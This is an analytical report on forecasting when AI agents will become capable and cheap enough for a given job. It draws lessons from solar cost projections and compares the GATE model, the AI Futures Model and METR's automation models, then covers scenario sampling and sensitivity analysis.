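The definition of the product has to stay fixed from the first price in the record to the last year of the forecast, which is difficult. Farmer and Lafond's data on television sets recorded only their price, although the sets improved greatly. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a much better unit, though even there cleaner and safer power costs more. AI has no equivalent unit. A benchmark score can rise because a model saw the questions in training, and "an agent that does sixteen days of work" may mean one that succeeds half the time or one that hardly ever fails, so the definition has to include the success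 rate.

Two yearly changes are too few to estimate *s* reliably. Farmer and Lafond's full formula, which allows for the error in estimating *s*, works only with more than three yearly changes. The 4.2 above therefore assumes that *s* is estimated from other data, such as data on other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster-improving technologies were also noisier, with *s* roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76μ. For a price that falls fivefold a year, this gives an *s* of about 1.2, and the five-year forecast would have a standard error of about a factor of 180. However, this extrapolates far beyond their sample, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, became cheaper by a factor of only 2.3 a year.

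The inspectorate needs a date, which is easier to forecast than a price when prices fall quickly. If prices fall fivefold each year, a hundredfold drop takes a little under three years. With two years of data, the standard error of that date is roughly ten months if *s* is 0.5 and about two years if *s* is 1.2. The choice of rate to project can matter more than these shocks, since the slower rates measured for AI would add several years to the wait.

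### How solar projections went wrong

Many of the cost projections behind climate policy come from integrated assessment models. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared 2,905 such projections, produced by nine modelling teams, with the actual fall in the investment cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020. It actually cost about $20. The International Energy Agency's cost projections were also consistently too high.

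Many IAMs already used Wright's law, but modellers added limits to it. One was a floor cost, below which the modelled price could not fall. Way and colleagues collected floor costs that modellers had reported between 1997 and 2020, and real solar costs had repeatedly dropped below them. Another limit was a cap on how fast solar power could grow. Under Wright's law, slower growth also means slower cost reduction, so a cap that is too low makes the forecasts of both growth and cost wrong.

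The limits were meant to stop models from adding solar panels faster than factories and power grids could manage. Without them, this could happen because many IAMs choose the cheapest path with perfect knowledge of the future, including how buying panels will make them cheaper. Way and colleagues accept that some limit on growth probably exists, but they object that modellers had little evidence for the values they chose, and that every such limit biases the result towards expensive solar power.

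Old data made the projections worse. LUT University, in Finland, reports that most of the models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relied on solar investment costs above $1,000 per kilowatt in 2050, even though large plants were already substantially cheaper. A model that starts from an outdated price can be wrong in every later year even if its rate of decline is right.

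These errors affect the choice of policy as well as its expected cost. *The impact of cost reductions in renewables* reports that assuming cheaper renewables in an IAM reduced the value of carbon capture, a competing way to cut emissions, by 15% to 96%.

### Forecasting without the limits

Way and colleagues projected the same technologies with a version of Wright's law that includes random shocks. They estimated each technology's learning rate and volatility from its own history, and set no minimum cost. They forecast costs along three deployment paths that they wrote by hand, rather than trying to predict how much solar power the world would build. In the fastest path, the world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050, and the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in that year is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

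The fast path had about an 80% chance of costing less than continuing with fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. The expected saving was roughly $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%. The result depends on a deployment path that the researchers call subjective, and it doesn't show that governments and companies will follow that path. The method also did less well on electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water, because their price record is short and volatile, and AI's price record is more like theirs than like solar's.

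IAM modellers usually call their results projections rather than forecasts, because each one depends on assumptions about policy. That is a fair defence of a single scenario but a weaker defence of 2,905 projections that all miss in the same direction, especially when governments use them to estimate what a policy will cost.

Modellers have also updated their work. In 2021, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study of how cheaper renewables change low-emission scenarios. PIK's *Accelerated renewables-based electrification paves the way for a post-fossil future* adds that the outcome depends on storage, flexible demand and hydrogen for uses that cannot run directly on electricity.

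Researchers disagree about how much bias remains. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that projections had improved but were still too high. Large solar plants cost about $500 per kilowatt on average at the end of 2023. The studies' average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630, and the upper end would mean that costs rise.

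Baumgärtner and Farmer are less critical. They compared their own forecasts with about 570 projections for 2040 from 13 IAMs in the IPCC's latest scenario database, allowing for how much solar and wind power each scenario built. For solar, 85% of the projections were above their median forecast. Most of that gap disappeared when they corrected the outdated starting costs, which suggests that the models' rates of decline are now reasonable. The spread was still too narrow, with no solar projection in the lowest 15% of their forecast range, so agreement among the models was a poor measure of certainty.

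Costs can also stall. The average cost of solar electricity rose from $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $44 in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. One flat year is well within the normal variation around a 10% trend, so it isn't evidence that costs have reached a floor.

### When a limit is real

In 2022, Way and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for floor costs. Four years later, Baumgärtner and Farmer found some for wind power by splitting its cost into parts. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of everything else in a wind farm, including installation, has not fallen in almost three decades of data. Bigger turbines may be harder to install, which would cancel out the gains from experience. If both trends continue, the cost of wind electricity will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.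 In solar power, panels and installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year, with no sign of a floor. The median forecast for solar in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law. The Wright's law forecast is higher because solar can't keep growing at its present rate once it supplies most of the world's energy.

AI costs could flatten in the same way as wind costs. For example, an agent might use $1,000 of computing on a job, and a person might spend $50 of paid time checking the result. If computing becomes ten times cheaper each year and the cost of checking stays the same, the total falls from $1,050 to $150 after one year, $60 after two and $51 after three. The total falls sevenfold in the first year, but by the third it has almost stopped falling. Although computing is a hundred times cheaper after two years, the total never falls a hundredfold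 because checking still costs $50.

Computing costs fall through hardware improvement, algorithmic progress and price competition. If the last two stopped, hardware improving by a factor of 1.43 a year would take about 13 years to deliver a hundredfold drop. An analyst who projects only the total price can't represent that slowdown.

The solar record is a reason to doubt a single fixed floor, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts will err in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond point out that American forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A scenario family can treat the floor as another uncertain quantity and include some futures with no floor. The analyst should discard any floor above a price somebody already pays. Whether the remaining floors matter depends on the decision. For example, a floor at a thousandth of the first sixteen-day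 agent's price would not affect the inspectorate, which needs to open once the price has fallen a hundredfold.

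## Models that turn cost and capability rates into futures

The inspectorate formula treats the doubling time *d* and the yearly price factor *f* as independent, but in practice the two rates affect each other. When computing gets cheaper, a developer can train a larger model for the same money, and larger models can usually do more. More capable models earn revenue, which pays for chips and researchers, and they also take over some of the research. That research makes computing cheaper still.

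Revenue has grown fast enough for this loop to matter. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth in frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Its revenue has grown about 10 times a year, compared with 3 to 4 times for OpenAI, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster than before.

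Feedback changes the inspectorate's timing. If the first doubling of task length took 12 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, four doublings would take about 35 months instead of 48. Feedback also makes some rows of the table less plausible. If task length doubles every three months, a lot of money and AI labour is probably going into research, so prices are unlikely to fall slowly, although strong demand can also push up chip rents.

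Two public models work out these links. GATE tracks money through the world economy, while the AI Futures Model tracks research inside one leading AI company.

### The price of effective compute in GATE

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is an integrated assessment model that Epoch AI released in March 2025. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates quantities such as investment and technical progress, which simpler models take as inputs. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), starts from the price of effective compute:

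price of effective compute = 1 / (*H* × *S*)

Hardware efficiency, *H*, is the number of calculations a dollar's worth of chips can perform in a year. Software efficiency, *S*, is how much each calculation achieves compared with one at the start of 2025. If *H* doubles and *S* triples, the price of achieving the same result falls to a sixth. Better software gets more out of every chip already in use, but only those who buy new chips benefit from better hardware.

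Both quantities grow through research, and the equations have the same form:

yearly growth rate of *H* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × (spending on hardware research)^λ

yearly growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × (spending on software research)^λ

Hardware and software each have their own values of θ, φ and λ. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending helps. In its documentation, Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14 for both, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%. The gain is small because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way, and part of a bigger budget goes on higher prices.

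The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. A negative φ would mean that old discoveries make new ones easier. Epoch AI sets φ through the ratio λ/φ, which it calls the returns to research. The defaults are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, which make φ about 0.03 and 0.11 respectively. After a tenfold improvement in software efficiency, a developer has to spend 10^(1/1.25), or about 6.3 times as much, to keep software improving at the same rate. After a tenfold improvement in hardware, the required increase is only to about 1.6 times as much.

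The ratio λ/φ also determines whether feedback speeds up progress. If research spending rises in proportion to software efficiency, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−φ), so it keeps rising if λ/φ is above 1 and keeps falling if it is below 1. The default for software is just above 1, but Epoch AI's sources found values between 0.5 and 3 in different areas of software, so it is unclear whether growth would speed up or slow down.

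The remaining constant, θ, makes the model match the growth rates at the start of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that hardware efficiency doubles about every 2.5 years and software efficiency about every 16 months, so the price of effective compute falls by a factor of roughly 2.2 in the first year. Combining measured progress in algorithms and hardware gave a faster fall, by a factor of about four a year. Epoch AI chose a slow rate for software because it expects progress towards automating all work to be slower than progress on narrow benchmarks.

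GATE also has a version of the cost floor that caused trouble in solar forecasts. The growth rates of *H* and *S* fall linearly as the logarithm of each variable approaches its maximum. By default, hardware can reach 100,000 times its starting value and software 10,000 times. Once software has improved a hundredfold, halfway to its limit in orders of magnitude, it grows at half the rate it otherwise would. Together, the two limits set the lowest possible price at one billionth of the starting price, too low to affect the next few years. But Epoch AI considers any software limit from 100 to a trillion plausible, and a limit of 100 would slow progress early.

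Money alone can't expand computing quickly, because chip factories take around two years to build. In GATE, the cost of adding chips therefore rises steeply when investors try to add many at once. About 30% of existing chips wear out or fail each year.

### From computing to automated work

A developer can use effective compute to train a model or to run it, and each use can partly replace the other:

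capability = size of training run × (running multiplier)^(1/*m*)

The running multiplier is the computation the model uses on a task divided by the minimum it could use. *GATE* gives an example with a training run of 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), a multiplier of up to 100 and an *m* of 2. The square root of 100 is 10, so the system can do whatever a model with a training run of 10^31 FLOP could do using the minimum computation per task.

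This trade-off links the two rates in the inspectorate formula. In the paper's example, a task that models can only just do takes a hundred times as much computation as it will once training runs are ten times larger. The invented price gap for the first sixteen-day agent is also a hundredfold. The computation for that task falls tenfold a year if training runs take two years to grow tenfold, and by a factor of about 3.2 a year if they take four. Cheaper computing lowers the cost further in both cases. Under these equations, slower growth in capability therefore also means that prices for new abilities fall more slowly. By default, GATE allows a much larger multiplier of 100,000, which is equivalent to a training run about 300 times larger.

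The model then converts capability into the share of the world's work that AI can do. This share stays constant until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase until AI can do every task. Epoch AI puts full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP, almost eleven factors of ten above the largest training run at the start of 2025, and the threshold about six factors of ten below full automation. Since AI already does about 10% of tasks when the simulation starts, each tenfold increase past the threshold adds about 15 percentage points.

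The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report that compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch AI allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41. This requirement, the width of the automation range, and the returns to hardware and software research are among the settings that most affect GATE's results.

Once AI can do a task, the available computing power determines how many "digital workers" do it. How much they add to total output depends on the work that AI can't do yet. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks raises total output only 2.25 times, because people still have to do the other two thirds.

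Finally, the economy's output pays for consumption, ordinary capital, new chips, hardware research and software research. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides the money to give households the most valuable consumption over time. As output grows, the planner has more to spend on chips and research, which lower the price of effective compute again.

### What GATE produces with its default settings

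The default results are extreme. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that during automation the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its historical average of about 3% a year, and that even on conservative assumptions there is enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

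By default the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They added three optional brakes to the model:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

With all three brakes on growth included, the economy still grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is hard to justify either confident scepticism about rapid growth or near-certainty that it will happen.

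GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Adding the first two brakes lowers the share to about 15%, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including fear of regulation or taxes and the cost of automating physical work, but say they cannot tell which is most important. They see the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. The gap also makes the model's dates less reliable, because in the first year the planner buys chips and research that real investors did not, and every later year builds on them.

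GATE omits several things that matter for a family of scenarios built on cost and capability rates. It has no competing companies and produces no market prices, so it can't represent the price wars and profit margins that account for part of the measured fall in AI prices. It treats all algorithmic progress as extra computation, although some advances make old abilities cheaper while others create new ones. It places no limit on training data, and its digital workers can do physical tasks without robots. It also holds technology outside AI fixed, which makes growth too low.

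In GATE, research depends on spending, and the model does not separately represent who does the work. AI can therefore speed up research only by growing the economy that funds it. Potlogea and Ho note that a rapid burst of software self-improvement in the model would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. Epoch AI advises readers to use the results for their general pattern rather than exact numbers, and its impact report for 2025 still lists calibration with real-world data as further work.

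### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and updated it in 2026. The model leaves out the wider economy and represents AI research in more detail. Users specify how many chips and researchers the leading AI company will have in each year. The model then calculates how fast the company's software improves, how much of the research AI can do and when AI reaches certain milestones. Its builders say that only some of the settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

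Progress has three stages, though the same equations apply throughout:

1. **Automating coding.** AI gradually takes over programming, which lets the company run experiments sooner. The stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the company's whole programming staff.
2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI software research.
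3. **Self-improvement.** AI researchers improve their own successors, with outcomes that range from superintelligence within months to a slowdown that only more chips can end.

In the last stage, AI gets better at finding ideas while ideas get harder to find. With the builders' median settings, the second effect is larger, so each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if only AI's research taste (its skill at picking experiments) improved. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress can accelerate without extra chips. Which effect is larger depends on how much better the best researchers are than average ones at picking experiments, how quickly AI's taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

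A few of the model's many settings matter much more than the rest. One that is important for when the Automated Coder arrives determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less extra effective compute than the last, which would make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

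METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing this one setting can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. In the December 2025 forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential one moved the date from 2029 to 2034. With an exponential trend in which the time horizon doubled every four months, as it seemed to be doing by then, the date was 2030.

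Kwa built a model with 8 parameters to replace the 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main equation is

yearly increase in *S* = (*L*/(1 − *a*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *a* is the share of research tasks that AI can do and *C* is computing. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the number of people available for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and computing help. Dividing both sides by *S* shows that β has the same effect as φ in GATE, where a higher value makes software improve more slowly as it becomes more efficient.

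In this model's median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A high β and a slow conversion of effective compute into automation delay that date the most, but even a β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, only moves it to 2034. The share of progress that comes from labour matters surprisingly little, because labour and compute both grow fast. Kwa says that testing the model against the past probably isn't feasible, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

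### Three ways to date full coding automation

The AI Futures Model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Nobody has measured this, so the builders extrapolate a measurable quantity to the level they associate with an Automated Coder. The first version used METR's time horizons. The 2026 update added coding speed-up and revenue, and each forecaster now combines the three using their own weights.

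Time horizons are easier to measure than coding speed-up, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. However, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo has asked whether a month is enough or a hundred years is necessary, and possibly no finite length would be enough. The forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend curves upward.

**Coding speed-up.** A speed-up of 2 means AI doubles programmers' speed, and 1 means it makes no difference. The builders assume the excess over 1 grows exponentially, at least for now. In a simplified version of the method, Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

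Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the exact definition of an Automated Coder matters much less than it does for time horizons. The estimate of the present speed-up matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly a lower bound, and METR thinks the study underestimated the effect. Starting from 1.04 lengthens the wait from 21 months to about 44. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff showed a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying a doubling time of about two months. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that would distort the doubling time only if the bias had been growing. Kokotajlo still used a slower rate, partly because other researchers he respects think the doubling time is longer.

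Code output offers a check that doesn't rely on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July research note, METR (2026) calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output, including work other than coding. Every standard economic model it tried gave more than double the output. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and the two kinds of work combine in the simplest standard way, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no wordier, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it.

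The builders link the leading AI developer's revenue to capability, and guess how much the company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue reflects what customers actually paid, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers instead of training new models.

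Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the settings for all three and the rest of the model is the same. The model's builders tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

### How new equations moved the forecast

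Before the AI Futures Model, the same group used a simpler model for AI 2027. With median settings, that model had a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, arriving in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The December 2025 model gave December 2031. The forecast therefore moved by between 3¼ and 5 years in the eight months after AI 2027 came out. The builders broke down the five-year difference as follows:

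| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI that helps with research but can't yet do all the coding | 2 years |
| Including the computing that experiments need, as well as labour | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the total came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The builders say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

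Much of the largest change came from correcting an oversight in the AI 2027 model, which left out diminishing returns to research. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it doubled, software efficiency grew twice as fast indefinitely. With diminishing returns, which GATE represents by φ, the extra growth fades because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. The AI 2027 model also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder, partly because of a programming error.

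The AI 2027 model's equation for software progress left out diminishing returns, a problem that varying the model's settings would not have exposed. The same was true of the missing prices in World3. The 2026 update changed the equations again, adding the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can use new algorithms. This addition makes the fastest self-improvement less likely. The builders' forecast dates for the Automated Coder changed little, even with two new ways of estimating them.

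### What each model takes as given

The models differ most in which quantities they calculate and which the user sets. METR's simpler model is closer to the AI Futures Model than to GATE.

| | GATE | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | Efficiency and growth rates in 2025; returns to research; effective compute needed to automate all work | The leading company's chips and staff in each year; current trends in time horizon, coding speed-up or revenue | Computing and staff in each year; the share of research that AI can do in 2026 |
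| Calculates | Investment; price and quantity of effective compute; automated share of all work; economic growth | Software efficiency; automation of coding and research taste; dates of milestones | Software efficiency; automated share of AI research |
| How AI speeds up research | A richer economy spends more on research | AI writes code and later chooses experiments | AI takes over tasks and people do the rest |
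| Important omissions | Market prices, competition, data, AI doing the research | The wider economy, automated chip research and production | The same, and research taste as a separate skill |

In the terms of robust decision making, the AI Futures Model treats computing supply as an uncertainty (X), while GATE calculates it from the model's relationships (R). Someone studying a limit on chip exports can enter a lower chip supply directly into the AI Futures Model, but the model does not calculate whether lower revenue then reduces supply further. GATE includes this kind of feedback, although its all-knowing planner invests far more than real companies do.

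Neither model gives the date the inspectorate needs. The AI Futures Model tracks an AI company's own research and provides little information about what a hospital would pay for an agent. GATE tracks the cost of computation, but its tasks are unnamed, so nothing in it corresponds to sixteen days of skilled work. An analyst could take the growth of effective compute from either model and use data to estimate how it affects time horizon and the price of an agent. The rates of change in time horizon and price would then move together, though both estimated links would have their own uncertainties.

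### How fast capability was growing in late 2026

All these models need a starting growth rate. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In the AI Futures Model, a fixed number of points corresponds to a fixed multiple of effective compute, so a linear rise in the index means exponential growth in effective compute. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. That model could be an unusually good release, so one score isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper.

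METR first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, they doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the inspectorate's four doublings take 14 months instead of 28. The tests cover only coding tasks, and AI companies work especially hard to improve their models' coding, so the time horizon for hospital or bank work may grow more slowly.

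The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

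Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

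Faster AI progress can have causes other than AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

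Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence fits several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

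METR's November estimate is hard to reconcile with its simpler model from February. In that model, α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 speeds up software progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4, but METR's guess about AI's contribution implies about 1.6. Researchers may be getting more help than the code figures suggest, labour may matter more than Kwa assumed, or the benchmarks may overstate the acceleration. AI could also be speeding up research well before it can do all of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

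For the inspectorate, an acceleration would make price more important relative to capability. Suppose task length doubled every 3.5 months before the acceleration and then sped up as much as the benchmark scores did. Four doublings would take about 10 months at 1.4 times the old pace, or a little over 7 months at 1.9 times. The price of the sixteen-day agent would still have to fall a hundredfold, which takes almost three years if it falls by a factor of 5 each year. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the opening date would then come from *f*.

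## Choosing ranges and generating the family

To build a scenario family, an analyst decides which inputs to vary, gives each a range, selects the combinations to run, adds alternative equations and then checks which inputs drive the results. Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018) found that researchers had developed many ways to analyse such runs but had said little about how to design them. The design can change which uncertainties look important and which plans look safe.

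### Choosing parameters by their effect on the decision

The inspectorate formula, adapted to a longer task, is small enough to follow through every step. Suppose the government now cares about jobs that take a skilled person 32 working days, while today's agents manage one day. It wants to know how many years will pass before an agent can do such a job and costs no more than the person. With invented round numbers,

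*T* = *D* × log₂(32) + ln(100) / ln(*a*)

*D* is the doubling time of the time horizon and *a* is the factor by which cost falls each year, corresponding to *d* and *f* in the earlier formula. The horizon has to double five times, and an agent that can only just do the job costs 100 times as much as a person.

All four numbers are uncertain, and so are many things outside the formula. A quick way to decide which ones to vary is to convert each uncertainty into a delay. If costs fall tenfold a year:

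- A 20% rise in chip rents, passed on in full to buyers, adds about four weeks.
- A requirement of 64 days instead of 32 adds one doubling, or 4 to 12 months.
- A starting ratio of 1,000 instead of 100 adds a year.
- A doubling time of 12 months instead of 4 adds three years and four months.

The inspectorate takes four years to build, so the analyst can ignore the rents. A real study would vary the other three. The example varies only *D* and *a* so that the whole family fits in one table.

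Lempert and colleagues want modellers to add detail only where it helps to choose between policies. Their own world model left out education, however, so they could not use it to test a schools policy or count schooling as a benefit. They accept that anyone who considers education crucial could easily challenge their analysis.

### Setting the ranges

A range should include the values that most experts expect and those that informed dissenters would defend. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to err on the side of including implausible futures. Including one takes some computing time, and analysts can remove it later if a conclusion depends on it. If they leave out a future that then happens, the government may have chosen a plan that fails in it.

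In their study, a computer searched for the worst case for a policy that strictly limited the growth of pollution. It found a future in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had historically. With the other inputs held at their worst-case values, the policy could fail at any cost above about three times the historical level. The analysts could then ask whether a threefold rise was believable, which is easier to discuss than a tenfold one. However, the same future had poorer economies growing by 7.5% a year for a century, which was also open to question.

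Ranges can also be too wide. A family that contains every imaginable future supports no conclusion, because every plan fails somewhere in it. Physical laws, accounting rules and well-established patterns, such as the way new technologies spread, help rule out some futures.

In the example, *D* takes the values 4, 8 and 12 months. The time horizons of recent models have doubled in slightly less than 4 months, so a real study would include lower values. *a* takes the values 3, 10 and 30, which cover most published estimates of how fast cost falls at fixed capability but leave out the slowest.

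*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) discusses the economist Edward Leamer's argument that honest ranges can produce an inconveniently wide spread of results, which tempts modellers to narrow the ranges until the output looks acceptable. Someone who wants to delay a decision has the opposite incentive, since very wide ranges make any result look inconclusive. Publishing the ranges and the reasons for them before the first run would make both kinds of adjustment easier to spot.

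### Sampling designs

The simplest design is a grid, also called a full factorial design, which runs every combination of a few chosen values. Three values for each rate give nine futures, with *T* in years:

| Time horizon doubles every | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year | Cost falls 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.86 | 3.67 | 3.02 |
| 8 months | 7.53 | 5.33 | 4.69 |
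| 12 months | 9.19 | 7.00 | 6.35 |

A grid this small is easy to read, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Testing every combination of three values for each of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters would take about 5.6 quadrillion runs.

Random sampling, often called Monte Carlo, avoids this problem by drawing a value for every input in each run. The analyst can stop after any number of runs. By chance, though, some points cluster and leave gaps elsewhere.

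Latin hypercube sampling spreads the points more evenly. For nine runs, the analyst divides each range into nine equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the doubling times with the cost factors at random. The nine runs cover nine different values of each input, whereas the grid covers only three. Lempert and colleagues used this method to cover 41 uncertain inputs with 5,000 runs. It works less well with few runs per input, because the random pairing can make two unrelated inputs rise and fall together.

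Quasi-random sampling places each new point according to where the earlier ones fell. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) describes it as widely recommended because simple random sampling can give less precise estimates of how much each input matters.

With any sampling method, the analyst must also choose a scale. If *a* is equally likely to take any value from 3 to 30, costs fall more than tenfold a year in about three quarters of the futures. If the analyst instead samples the logarithm of *a* evenly over the same range, the share is slightly under half.

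Even a well-spread sample can miss a small corner where a plan fails badly. *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes open exploration, which samples the whole space, from directed search, in which an algorithm looks for particular outcomes, such as the worst one. One study it cites used directed search to find developments that could badly damage the competitive position of European container ports.

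### Adding alternative equations

The formula for *T* assumes that the cost starts to fall only once an agent can do the job. Another analyst might argue that the cost ratio is already 100 for shorter tasks and falling, so longer tasks will start at the lower ratio. The two waits would then overlap, and *T* would be the longer of them. Across the nine futures, *T* would range from 1.7 to 5.0 years instead of 3.0 to 9.2. The rising cost of record-setting AI performance favours the original formula, because it suggests that new abilities are still expensive when they first appear. But the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out the alternative.

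*The Exploratory Modeling Workbench* (Kwakkel, 2017) explains how to include such a disagreement in the sampling. The analyst adds an input whose values are labels instead of numbers, such as "waits add up" and "waits overlap", and each label selects an equation. With this third input, the example would have 18 futures. If the rival views are too different to fit in one program, the analyst can run separate models. Lempert and colleagues point out that this saves rewriting code but makes it hard to create futures that lie between the views.

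Kwakkel's EMA (exploratory modelling and analysis) Workbench is a free, open-source Python library. It treats any simulation as a function that takes uncertainties and policy levers as inputs and returns outcomes. In the simplest case, the user specifies only the uncertain inputs, their ranges and the outcomes to record, and the software draws the samples, runs the model and stores the results. It offers grids, random sampling and Latin hypercubes, and it connects to Excel, so a ministry with a spreadsheet model would not have to rewrite it. The documentation (EMA Workbench, 2026) covers version 3.0, dated March 2026.

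### Finding which inputs drive the results

After the runs, a sensitivity analysis shows how much of the variation in the results comes from each input. Many analysts vary one input at a time. They set every input to a central value, move one to its minimum and maximum, record how the results change, then reset that input and repeat with the next.

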